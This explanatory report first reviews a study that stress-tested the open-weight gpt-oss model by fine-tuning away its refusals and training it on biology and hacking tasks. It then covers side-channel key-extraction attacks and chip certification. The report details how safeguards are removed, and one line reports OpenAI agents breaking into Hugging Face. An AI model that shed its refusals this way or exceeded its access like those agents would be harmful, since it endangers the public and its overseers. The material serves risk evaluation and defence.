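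Small differences in the table mean little. Wallace and colleagues scored gpt-oss one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, but o3 has the highest score in OpenAI's model card. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI tested the released one, and that difference may be enough to reverse a one-point lead.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss after MFT did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Asking the model each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer didn't improve its scores.

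Missing knowledge might have been holding gpt-oss back, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To check the effect of the halving, the researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well in biology, so Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on more biology data might not give an attacker much of a quick gain. Half of a dataset can still cover most of the same facts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the documents that OpenAI removed entirely. The researchers list restoring those documents as something that could raise the scores.

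### Cybersecurity

The 264 training challenges came from the high-school, university and uncategorised levels of public hacking competitions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) raised the score slightly, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI reports in the model card that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

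Wallace and colleagues then tried to raise the score with supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps at a time and choose the best one. Neither method added more than four points.

They treated larger numbers of retries separately, because an attacker can simply run the model until an exploit works. To estimate how many attempts that would take, they fitted the formula

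pass@*k* = 100 × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)],

where pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones.

With the fitted values, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. They think making so many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system. For an attacker who can retry that often, retries add more to capability in this domain than MFT did.

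The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints.

### Why biology gained more

The two domains started in different positions on all three sources of a gap: refusals, mishandled formats or tools, and missing knowledge or skill.

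Refusals were a large problem in biology, though mainly on the long-form questions. The other three tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the model rarely refused them. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove.

The browser helped in biology partly because it can supply facts that the weights lack, so not all of the improvement is hidden ability that training brought out. In cybersecurity, the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

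Most of the remaining cybersecurity failures were general problems with working independently. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Training can in principle fix these faults, but Wallace and colleagues think gpt-oss had already had so much such training before release that a little more made no difference. The 264 mostly easier challenges used for the extra training may also have been too few to help, and the results fit either explanation.

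Results from later OpenAI models suggest that more extensive cybersecurity training can improve performance. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, that OpenAI trained for security research. OpenAI says this version is better than the original at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Fewer refusals could explain some of the improvement, since the standard model with its guardrails on completed only 1.5% of requests in an internal test of higher-risk work, while the cyber version completed 95%.

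The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI is describing its own closed models, which are far stronger than gpt-oss, but the claim is still a reason not to conclude from the 2025 result that fine-tuning never helps in cybersecurity.

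### Did the release add little risk?

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what attackers already had, but would not significantly advance the frontier. The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm as limited. This conclusion depends on an uneven comparison with rival open models. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools, because they lacked the capacity to run malicious fine-tuning on every model.

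The effect of this is easier to see in symbols. Let *m* be the measured lead, meaning the score of gpt-oss after MFT minus the rival's score as tested. Let *u* be the capability that MFT failed to bring out of gpt-oss, and *v* the capability that the lighter testing failed to bring out of the rival. Then

true lead = *m* + *u* − *v*.

If *v* is larger than *u*, the study overstated gpt-oss's lead, and so how much it added. That seems likely in biology, because the rivals had no domain training. *v* therefore includes everything such training would have added, while *u* includes only what was left to gain after a serious attempt. Wallace and colleagues also expect that most differences in set-up favoured their own model. The uneven comparison therefore mostly supports their conclusion.

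The main exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. This was one of the two tests of practical laboratory work, where models were weakest, so a lead there could matter more than the same lead on textbook questions. Fine-tuning the rivals might have closed the gap, but nobody tried it.

Models with equal scores can also differ in who can use them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while the much larger DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 need several. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include ease of running or fine-tuning in the added risk.

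The uneven comparison is no reassurance about absolute risk, where only *u* matters. The researchers give several reasons to think *u* was above zero. Their training dataset was small and had gaps. It included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several copies of a model. An attacker with more data and better tools might have achieved more.

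Judging each release only against its rivals can also miss a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten open-weight models come out, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Every developer could truthfully call its contribution marginal, yet attackers would end up with a model that scores 20 points higher than before. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

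### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October. It had read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of MFT on o4-mini.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The recommendations included using training data closer to ProtocolQA, giving separate figures for refusals and real failures, and describing the assumed attacker more clearly. Some led to changes. For instance, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

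METR reports that OpenAI said it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the rows of METR's table add up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI reports only the total across all reviewers, saying it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR considers that OpenAI fully carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other.

That last request was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 and that OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, but they can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the High threshold.

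Fine-tuning may not have added much in biology. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The biology assessment therefore depended heavily on protocol debugging, which ProtocolQA tests. One of the three reviewers advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

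METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was wise, so its review isn't an endorsement of the release. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days, and didn't ask about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for anyone to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

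### Open-weight models since August 2025

Newer models have overtaken every model in the study. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. If the lag in biology is similar, open-weight models reached that level by about May 2026, even with a ten-month lag. A developer releasing a leading open-weight model now may not be able to report, as OpenAI did, that its model stays below High.

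Open-weight models have also advanced in cybersecurity, and one can now sometimes carry out a complete simulated attack. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced that model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British institute and its US counterpart shortly before the weights were due out. The institutes report no fine-tuning. They gave the model a cyber range with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. The result isn't directly comparable with the 0% for gpt-oss because OpenAI used different ranges.

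Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so anti-refusal training would probably add little to its cyber scores, as with gpt-oss. Domain training might add more, especially since the model already completes the attack occasionally, which would give reinforcement learning some successful attempts to learn from.

Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer in August 2026. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower after a set of tests. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, Muse Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 scored 48%; human experts average 22% on the original version. Meta inferred the cyber rating from Muse Glimmer being weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a closed model with the same rating, rather than from a separate test. Meta doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning in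 the card.

The stakes are higher with Meta's next release. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the company published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark model on 15 October 2026. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the news site SiliconANGLE, adds that the model builds on Muse Spark 1.2 and had extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services.

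In July, Meta (2026) rated the closed Muse Spark 1.1 as "high risk" before mitigations and released it because several layers of safeguards reduced that risk. The safeguards in Meta's services don't protect a downloaded copy. If the open version is about as capable as 1.1, its safety depends heavily on how well the extra training survives fine-tuning.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the wider dispute over open-weight releases. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to investigate after the safeguards on closed models blocked their work.

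Neither developers nor outside groups seem to have published a test like OpenAI's for the 2026 open-weight models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral, or for the GLM series. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten as Moonshot supplied it, so its success rate after a seven-figure training run is unknown.

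## How does a profiled attack extract a secret from a device?

A test can fail to reveal something because the test is too weak. Engineers who evaluate smart cards and other security chips have dealt with this problem for more than two decades. These chips hold a secret key, and the evaluator wants to know how hard it would be for a thief to recover it. The strongest method is a profiled attack, in which the attacker learns how a device leaks information by studying a copy whose secrets they know, then uses that knowledge to recover the target's unknown secret.

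### What a trace records

A chip stores data as bits, using transistors that switch between 0 and 1. Switching takes energy, so the chip draws more power when more bits change. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this part of the power:

*P* = *αCV*²*f*

Here *α* is the fraction of transistors that switch, *C* is the electrical load on them, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. *C*, *V* and *f* stay roughly constant from one operation to the next, but *α* depends on the data. For example, changing a stored eight-bit value from 00000000 to 11111111 switches all eight bits, while changing it to 00000001 switches only one. Chips also draw a small current when nothing switches, and this can depend on the stored values too.

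To record a chip's power use, an attacker puts a small resistor in its supply line and uses an oscilloscope to measure the voltage across the resistor, which is proportional to the current. A trace is the series of readings from one operation, such as an encryption. Each reading combines the effect of the data with noise from the rest of the chip and from the measuring equipment, and the noise is often much larger.

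Power is only one side channel. Chari, Rao and Rohatgi (2002), in *Template Attacks*, picked up electromagnetic signals from encryption hardware inside a closed server 15 feet away. The signals varied with the secret number the hardware was using. Some processors also report their power use to software, so the attacker may not need to be near the device.

### The template attack, step by step

A 16-byte key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But many ciphers process the key in pieces, so an attacker can recover it one byte at a time, with only 256 guesses for each byte.

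In AES, a widely used cipher, the chip combines a byte of input *x* with a byte of the key *k* and looks up the result in a public table *S*. This gives an intermediate value

*v* = *S*(*x* ⊕ *k*),

where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who knows *x* and guesses *k* can calculate *v*. If the guess is right, the trace should look like other traces in which the chip handled that *v*.

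Chari and colleagues, then at IBM, worked out how to make this comparison as precise as possible. Applied to *v*, their template attack has four steps:

1. **Record traces on the copy.** The attacker chooses the keys and inputs, so they know *v* for every trace. Chari and colleagues suggest about a thousand traces for each value.
2. **Find the informative moments.** The attacker averages the traces for each value, which removes most of the noise, and keeps the *N* moments where the averages differ most.
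3. **Fit a Gaussian for each value.** A Gaussian is a bell curve, here in *N* dimensions. It has a mean **m**ᵥ, which is the average signal at the *N* moments, and a covariance matrix **Σ**ᵥ, which describes how large the noise is at each moment and how the noise at different moments varies together. The pair (**m**ᵥ, **Σ**ᵥ) is the template for *v*.
4. **Score each key guess on the target.** The attacker records *n* traces from the target, works out which *v* each guess implies for each trace, and checks how well the trace fits that template.

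The fit of a trace **t** to the template for *v* is the Gaussian density

*p*ᵥ(**t**) = exp[−½ (**t** − **m**ᵥ)ᵀ **Σ**ᵥ⁻¹ (**t** − **m**ᵥ)] / √[(2π)^*N* |**Σ**ᵥ|].

The further the trace is from the mean, relative to the usual noise, the smaller this number is. The total score of a key guess is the sum of the logarithms over all the target's traces:

score(*k*) = ln *p*(**t**₁ | *v*₁) + ln *p*(**t**₂ | *v*₂) + … + ln *p*(**t**ₙ | *v*ₙ),

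where *vᵢ* = *S*(*xᵢ* ⊕ *k*) is the value that the guess implies for trace *i*. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a trace that says very little on its own still counts towards the total. The attacker picks the guess with the highest score. If the templates are exact, the noise is independent from trace to trace, and every key was equally likely to begin with, no other rule picks the right key more often.

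### An attack with a single trace

Chari and colleagues demonstrated the method on RC4, a cipher that mixes its key into a 256-byte table before encrypting. A well-designed system rarely repeats this setup step with the same key, so they assumed that the attacker gets only one trace and can't average out the noise. Comparing traces by eye did not work, because in one comparison two traces made with the same key differed more than two made with different keys.

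Chari and colleagues chose 42 moments in the part of the trace where the chip uses the first key byte, and tried to distinguish ten values of that byte, deliberately chosen to be very similar. In an earlier attempt, they had treated the 42 moments as independent and misclassified as many as 35% of the traces for some similar keys. With the full covariance matrix, they identified the byte correctly 99.3% of the time on average, and 98.1% of the time for the hardest value. They got much more out of a single trace by modelling the noise, which earlier attackers had tried to remove.

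They didn't test all 256 values, but on pessimistic assumptions they estimated a success rate of about 95% per byte. An attacker can do better by keeping every guess whose probability is within a factor of about 400 of the best one. This raises the estimated chance of keeping the right byte to 98.7% and leaves an average of 1.3 candidates. Extending their estimate to a 16-byte key gives roughly a 79% chance that the right key is on a final list of at most about 660 keys, which a computer could check almost instantly.

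### A worked example with one bit

Suppose a chip handles the same secret bit every time it runs, and only one moment in each trace is informative. The signal at that moment averages 0 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can learn little from a single trace, because the noise is twice as large as the difference between the two averages.

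For a reading *t*, the log of the odds in favour of a 1 changes by

[*t*² − (*t* − 1)²] / (2 × 2²) = (2*t* − 1) / 8.

If the bit is 1, *t* averages 1, so each trace adds an average of 0.125 nats to the log-odds. A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms, and adding 0.125 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.13. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so the average log-odds reach that level after about 37 traces.

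Now suppose the attacker's profile is wrong because the copy's signals were 0.4 higher than the target's. The templates then have means of 0.4 and 1.4, and the change in the log-odds becomes (2*t* − 1.8) / 8. A true 1 adds only 0.025 nats per trace on average, so the attacker needs about 184 traces to reach the same odds.

| | Exact profile | Profile 0.4 too high |
|---|---|---|
| **If the bit is 1** | | |
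| Average evidence per trace (nats) | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Traces for average log-odds of 99 to 1 | 37 | 184 |
| Traces to be right 99% of the time | 87 | About 2,165 |
| **If the bit is 0** | | |
| Average evidence per trace (nats) | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Traces for average log-odds of 99 to 1 | 37 | 21 |
| Traces to be right 99% of the time | 87 | 27 |

Because the evidence varies from one set of traces to another, an attacker who reaches odds of 99 to 1 on average is right less than 99% of the time. By an error formula that Chari and colleagues quote, an attacker with an exact profile would guess correctly about 94% of the time with 37 traces, and would need 87 traces to reach 99%.

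The bad profile weakens the attack even more by this stricter measure. It cuts the average evidence for a 1 to a fifth without reducing the noise, so the noise is five times larger relative to the signal and takes 25 times as many traces to average out.

The device leaks exactly the same signal in both columns. Only the attacker's model of it is worse.

### What the device leaks and what a profile extracts

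*A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2009) proposes measuring the device separately from the attacker. It measures the device by the mutual information (MI) between the key and the trace, which is how much seeing a trace reduces uncertainty about the key, on average.

In one simulation, a small cipher component had 16 equally likely keys, or 4 bits of uncertainty, and its power consumption depended on how many 1s were in the intermediate value. Without noise, one power trace reduced the uncertainty by about 2.03 bits, leaving about 1.97. With noise of standard deviation 1, a trace reduced it by only 0.50 bits.

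If *K* is the key, *L* the leakage in a trace and *H*(*K*) the initial uncertainty, then

MI(*K*; *L*) = *H*(*K*) + Σₖ Pr(*k*) Σₗ Pr_chip(*l* | *k*) log₂ Pr_chip(*k* | *l*).

Pr_chip describes the chip's true behaviour, so MI is the information an attacker with a perfect profile would get from a trace, and no attacker can extract more from the same measurements. But as the CESCA Lab points out, nobody knows the true probabilities, not even the chip's manufacturer.

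Renauld, Standaert and colleagues (2011), in *A Formal Study of Power Variability Issues and Side-Channel Attacks*, therefore introduced perceived information (PI), which replaces the last term with the attacker's own model:

PI(*K*; *L*) = *H*(*K*) + Σₖ Pr(*k*) Σₗ Pr_chip(*l* | *k*) log₂ Pr_model(*k* | *l*).

The traces still come from the real chip, but the attacker interprets them with an imperfect profile. PI equals MI if the profile is perfect and is lower otherwise. It can be negative if the profile assigns high probability to wrong values. An evaluator has to calculate PI on fresh traces, because a profile can fit the random noise in the traces used to build it, which would make PI too high on those traces.

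As a rule of thumb, the number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the information in each one:

- the best possible attack needs about *c* / MI traces
- an attack with a particular profile needs about *c* / PI traces

The constant *c* depends on the size of the secret and the success rate the attacker wants. An attack whose profile extracts half of the available information takes about twice as many traces as one whose profile extracts all of it. In *The Eurocrypt 2009 Evaluation Framework for SCAs, Revisited*, Standaert (2012) warns that researchers have proved this link between information and the number of traces only in very specific cases, but says it holds surprisingly well in practice.

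The rule works better for long attacks than for short ones. In a noiseless comparison by Standaert and colleagues, one simulated device revealed 2 bits per trace and another revealed 1.84. An attacker with a single trace was more likely to recover the key from the second device, with a probability of 5/16 compared with 1/4 for the first, but the first was easier to attack with more than two traces.

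PI is an average over all the possible secrets, so it can be high even when the profile does badly on one of them. In the one-bit example, MI is about 0.044 bits per trace, and the bad profile still has a PI of about 0.042, because the shift makes a 0 easier to recognise and a 1 harder. If the chip combined the secret bit with a random input bit that the attacker knew, it would handle a 0 in half the traces and a 1 in the other half. The errors would mostly cancel, and the attacker would need about 90 traces instead of 87 to be right 99% of the time, as the 4% drop in PI suggests. But if the chip handles the same bit every time and that bit is a 1, the attacker needs about 2,165 traces. Standaert and colleagues recommend checking the leakage for each key separately as well as on average.

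If the right key isn't first on the list, the attacker can try the other candidates in order. Standaert estimates that attackers can test between 2⁵⁰ and 2⁶⁰ keys this way, so a device can be insecure well before the attacker has enough traces to identify the key outright.

### How close is the evaluator to the limit?

An evaluator can measure PI but not MI, so they don't know how much more information a better profile would extract. *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* states that the quality of an evaluation may therefore depend heavily on the quality of the evaluator.

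*How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?* (Standaert, 2013) separates two causes of a poor profile. Estimation errors come from having too few traces and shrink as the evaluator records more. Assumption errors come from choosing the wrong kind of model, such as a Gaussian for non-Gaussian noise, and extra traces don't fix them. The paper's test looks for the point at which assumption errors become detectable above the estimation errors. Until then, they are probably no larger than the estimation errors, whose size the evaluator can measure.

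In Standaert's example, a template attack had a PI of 0.58. With 1,000 traces, the test found no assumption errors, and the estimation error was about 0.11. He concluded with low confidence that no attack could exceed a PI of 0.69, and with high confidence that none could exceed 0.80. A simpler model had a PI of 0.38 and a high-confidence limit of 0.96, so the worse profile also left more uncertainty about how much information a better one could extract. Standaert acknowledges that the method has no formal proof and that counterexamples exist.

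These limits also apply only to the recorded traces. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Evaluations of Leaking Cryptographic Devices* (2016), Standaert describes measurement as the one stage of an attack that still depends on engineering skill and has no guarantee of being close to optimal. If an evaluator discards an informative moment or mistakes removable interference for noise, later statistical analysis cannot recover the lost information.

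### Attacks without a profile

Many attackers can't get a copy of the device that they can program. They can still try a non-profiled attack, which uses a general assumption about how chips leak instead of a profile.

Differential power analysis, introduced by Kocher and colleagues in the late 1990s, is the classic example. For each guess of part of the key, the attacker predicts one bit of an intermediate value for every trace. They sort the traces into two groups by the predicted bit and subtract one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference spikes at the moment when the chip handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess leaves it close to zero because the traces were sorted more or less at random.

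Correlation power analysis uses more of the value. The attacker typically assumes that power rises with the number of 1s in the value, or with the number of its bits that change, and picks the key guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. Sanjaya and colleagues describe one such attack that used 1,500 traces to recover a complete AES key from a programmable chip.

This kind of attack proves that a device is vulnerable when it succeeds, but a failure could mean either that the device is secure or that its leakage doesn't follow the attacker's assumption. Renauld and colleagues measured 20 prototype chips and found that common assumptions, such as that power consumption depends on the number of 1s in the data being processed, stop holding as transistors shrink. An evaluator who relied on these assumptions could pass a chip that leaks in a less familiar way.

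Standaert and his colleagues also proved that no strategy can work on every device without assumptions about the device's physical behaviour. Some devices therefore can't be evaluated soundly without profiling, which is the main reason he recommends profiled attacks for evaluations. These attacks also let evaluators identify which operations leak and estimate the worst case.

Profiling is a weaker guide to what a typical thief will do. Standaert accepts that non-profiled attacks can be more realistic, and that with a few general intuitions about hardware they can succeed against a wide range of targets. Chari and colleagues likewise say the weakness of their method is that it needs an identical, programmable device. A profiled evaluation gives a safety margin, which is larger for a chip that attackers can't easily buy and program.

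### Profiling a protected chip

Designers often protect chips with masking, which splits each secret value into several random shares that reveal nothing individually, so an attacker has to combine the leakage from all of them. If the protection works perfectly, the number of traces needed grows in proportion to the noise variance raised to the power of the number of shares. Doubling the noise variance then doubles the number of traces for an unprotected chip, but multiplies it by eight for a chip with three shares.

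An evaluator who controls the copy's random numbers as well as its keys can profile each share separately, which makes the attack easier to build. An attacker may be able to get part of this advantage from a faulty device. *Templates as Master Keys*, by Agrawal, Rao and colleagues, shows how someone with a test card whose random-number generator is only slightly biased could build templates on it and use them against cards whose generators work properly.

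A neural network or another classifier can replace the Gaussian templates. The attacker trains it on traces from the copy, labelled with the intermediate values the chip was handling. Given a new trace, the classifier outputs a probability for each possible value, and the attacker combines these probabilities across traces much as before.

A neural network helps most when the leakage is hard to describe by hand. This happens with masked chips and with traces that start at slightly different times, which smears out the informative moments. Sanjaya and colleagues describe TransNet, a network designed to handle both, and its successor EstraNet, which needs less computation to process long traces. If the noise is Gaussian and the templates are accurate, a neural network cannot improve on the template attack, which already makes the best possible use of the chosen moments.

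### Moving a profile to another device

Two chips of the same model are never physically identical. Small manufacturing differences change how much power each transistor uses, and Renauld and colleagues report that chips that behave alike become harder to produce as their components shrink. A profile that fits the copy well may therefore fit the target badly, as in the one-bit example.

A large enough mismatch can defeat the attack completely. If the copy's signals in that example were 0.6 higher than the target's instead of 0.4, the templates for 0 and 1 would be at 0.6 and 1.6. When the true value on the target was 1, its signal would average 1, which is closer to the template for 0. Each additional trace would then, on average, make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. Standaert and colleagues call a profile "sound" if the attack's success rate approaches 100% as the number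 of traces grows without limit, so this profile would not be sound.

Attackers can reduce the problem by profiling several copies, so their model learns what the chips have in common. Sanjaya and colleagues cite X-DeepSCA, an attack on AES that trained a neural network on traces from four devices. It identified the secret value from a single trace with more than 99.9% accuracy on all four test devices. How many copies an attacker needs depends on how much the chips vary, and Standaert treats the number as an open question.

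An evaluator can often avoid this problem by profiling the chip under test, since they are allowed to set its keys. The result is closer to MI than most thieves would get with a profile from another chip. Standaert still considers this worst case the most reliable measure, even though real attackers may find it harder to exploit. The disadvantage of a poorly matched profile depends on the attacker, who can remove most of it by profiling more chips or happening to buy one that closely matches the target.

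## How strong an attacker do device certifiers assume?

An evaluator may be able to set a chip's keys, read its code and record as many traces as they like, but a thief rarely has all these advantages. Before a laboratory can certify a chip as secure, someone has to decide how many of them the assumed attacker has, and that decision can determine whether the chip passes.

In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (2020), Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues from universities, chip companies and the French government compared how well three evaluation approaches capture a product's true security. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, laboratories try known attacks and rate how difficult each one is. Under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic products, they mostly look for detectable leakage. Academic researchers have developed a third approach,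 backwards evaluation, which starts from the strongest attacker the evaluator can specify and removes that attacker's advantages one by one.

### Common Criteria: rating each attack

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a manufacturer makes security claims about a product, an accredited laboratory tests them, and a government agency oversees the process. The scheme has seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory checked the claims more rigorously, which doesn't necessarily make the product more secure. A separate scale describes the attackers the product should resist, from 1 (basic) to 5 (high attack potential).

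For smart cards, an industry group keeps a confidential list of attacks that laboratories have to consider. The EU's cybersecurity agency explains how to rate them in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (ENISA, 2025). The evaluator gives an attack points for six factors:

- the time it takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the inside knowledge of the product that it requires
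- the number of samples of the product that it uses up
- the equipment
- any special samples, such as "open samples" with protections switched off or samples with known secret keys

The evaluator scores two phases separately, finding the attack and repeating it, then adds the scores. Under ENISA's rules, the evaluator assumes that a different person repeats the attack using a script from whoever found it, so repeating it often takes less time and skill. Special samples can earn points only in the first phase, because nobody may use them when attacking a real target.

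The table applies ENISA's points to a hypothetical profiled attack that takes an expert a few weeks to develop with a known-key sample and more than a month without one.

| Factor in the invented attack | Finding it, with a known-key sample | Finding it, without one | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Number of samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
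| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Known-key sample | 5 | 0 | Not allowed |
| **Total** | **18** | **15** | **9** |

The attack scores 18 + 9 = 27 with the special sample and 15 + 9 = 24 without it. A lower score means the attack is easier, which is worse for the manufacturer. The evaluator normally reports the lower score, since a sensible attacker would choose the easier route.

However, the evaluator has to rate the whole attack as "not practical", even if it worked in the laboratory, when three conditions hold: the attack would be impractical without the special sample, such samples aren't publicly available, and the manufacturer formally states that users can't access the relevant function on a normal device. Common Criteria laboratories can therefore assume a very strong attacker when looking for weaknesses and a more realistic one when deciding whether an attack is practical.

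The scoring also rewards secrecy. An attacker who needs only public information gets no points for knowledge, but one who needs "sensitive" design details to find the attack gets 4, and one who needs "critical" details gets 6. This is a reasonable estimate of today's difficulty, because stealing a design takes effort. But a manufacturer that publishes its code for researchers to examine could receive a lower rating than one that hides the same code.

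Testing time is also limited. ENISA expects the tests of a new chip to take about three person-months. When an attack would take longer, the evaluator can extrapolate from partial results, but must justify the estimate with measurements or analysis.

Azouaoui and colleagues consider this approach much more rigorous than leakage testing alone. Their main concern is that the choice of attacks on the list has no published scientific basis. The strongest practical attack might combine several methods in a way that isn't on the list.

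The basic approach has not changed since their comparison. ENISA lists version 2 of the rating rules, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies. A draft European standard for smart-card platforms, *prEN 50764:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026), uses the moderate and high attack-potential levels to help manufacturers comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

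### EUCLEAK: a flaw that certification missed

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips. The affected products included the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. An attacker with physical access and a few minutes of electromagnetic recordings could extract a secret signing key and clone the login credential.

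The flaw was in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures, where the time taken by one calculation, a modular inversion, depended on secret data. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The list of required attacks is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether laboratories weren't told to check this calculation or checked it and missed the leak.

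Roche couldn't freely program a YubiKey, so he first studied a programmable card that contained a similar Infineon chip. ENISA's rules define a "sibling product" as one on sale that shares features with the certified product but has fewer protections or more functions. If an attacker can buy one, the manufacturer's control over test samples provides much less protection. Under the rules, evaluators should then lower the rating, but they can do so only if they know the sibling product exists.

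### FIPS 140-3: looking for leakage

A laboratory can avoid the work of building an attack by checking whether the traces depend on the data at all. In the usual test, the evaluator records one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. At each moment in the trace, they calculate

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m*, *s* and *n* are the average reading, the standard deviation and the number of traces in each set. By convention, a value of *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak.

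The number of traces determines how small a leak the test can find. If both sets contain *n* traces with the same noise *σ*, a true difference *δ* between their averages produces an average *t* of about

(*δ*/*σ*) × √(*n*/2).

With 5,000 traces in each set, *t* reaches 4.5 on average when the difference is 9% of the noise. With 50,000 in each, the difference need only be about 2.8% of the noise, but the test would still miss a leak of that size about half the time. An attacker who records more traces may be able to exploit a leak that the laboratory could not detect.

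FIPS 140-3 relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, for these tests. Its 2016 edition required 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, the highest. Azouaoui and colleagues found it unclear whether these numbers covered both sets together or each set. The laboratory could stop after looking for leaks if the cipher used one shared key, as AES does, but for public-key cryptography it also had to try attacks from a standard list, within limits on time and traces.

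Missing a leak matters more when the evaluator doesn't go on to attack the device. A Common Criteria evaluator who overlooks one leak can still break the device through another, but a laboratory that relies only on detection may certify a leaky device if it misses every leak. Azouaoui and colleagues cite work by Whitnall and Oswald showing that the 2016 edition required too few traces for a detection-only test.

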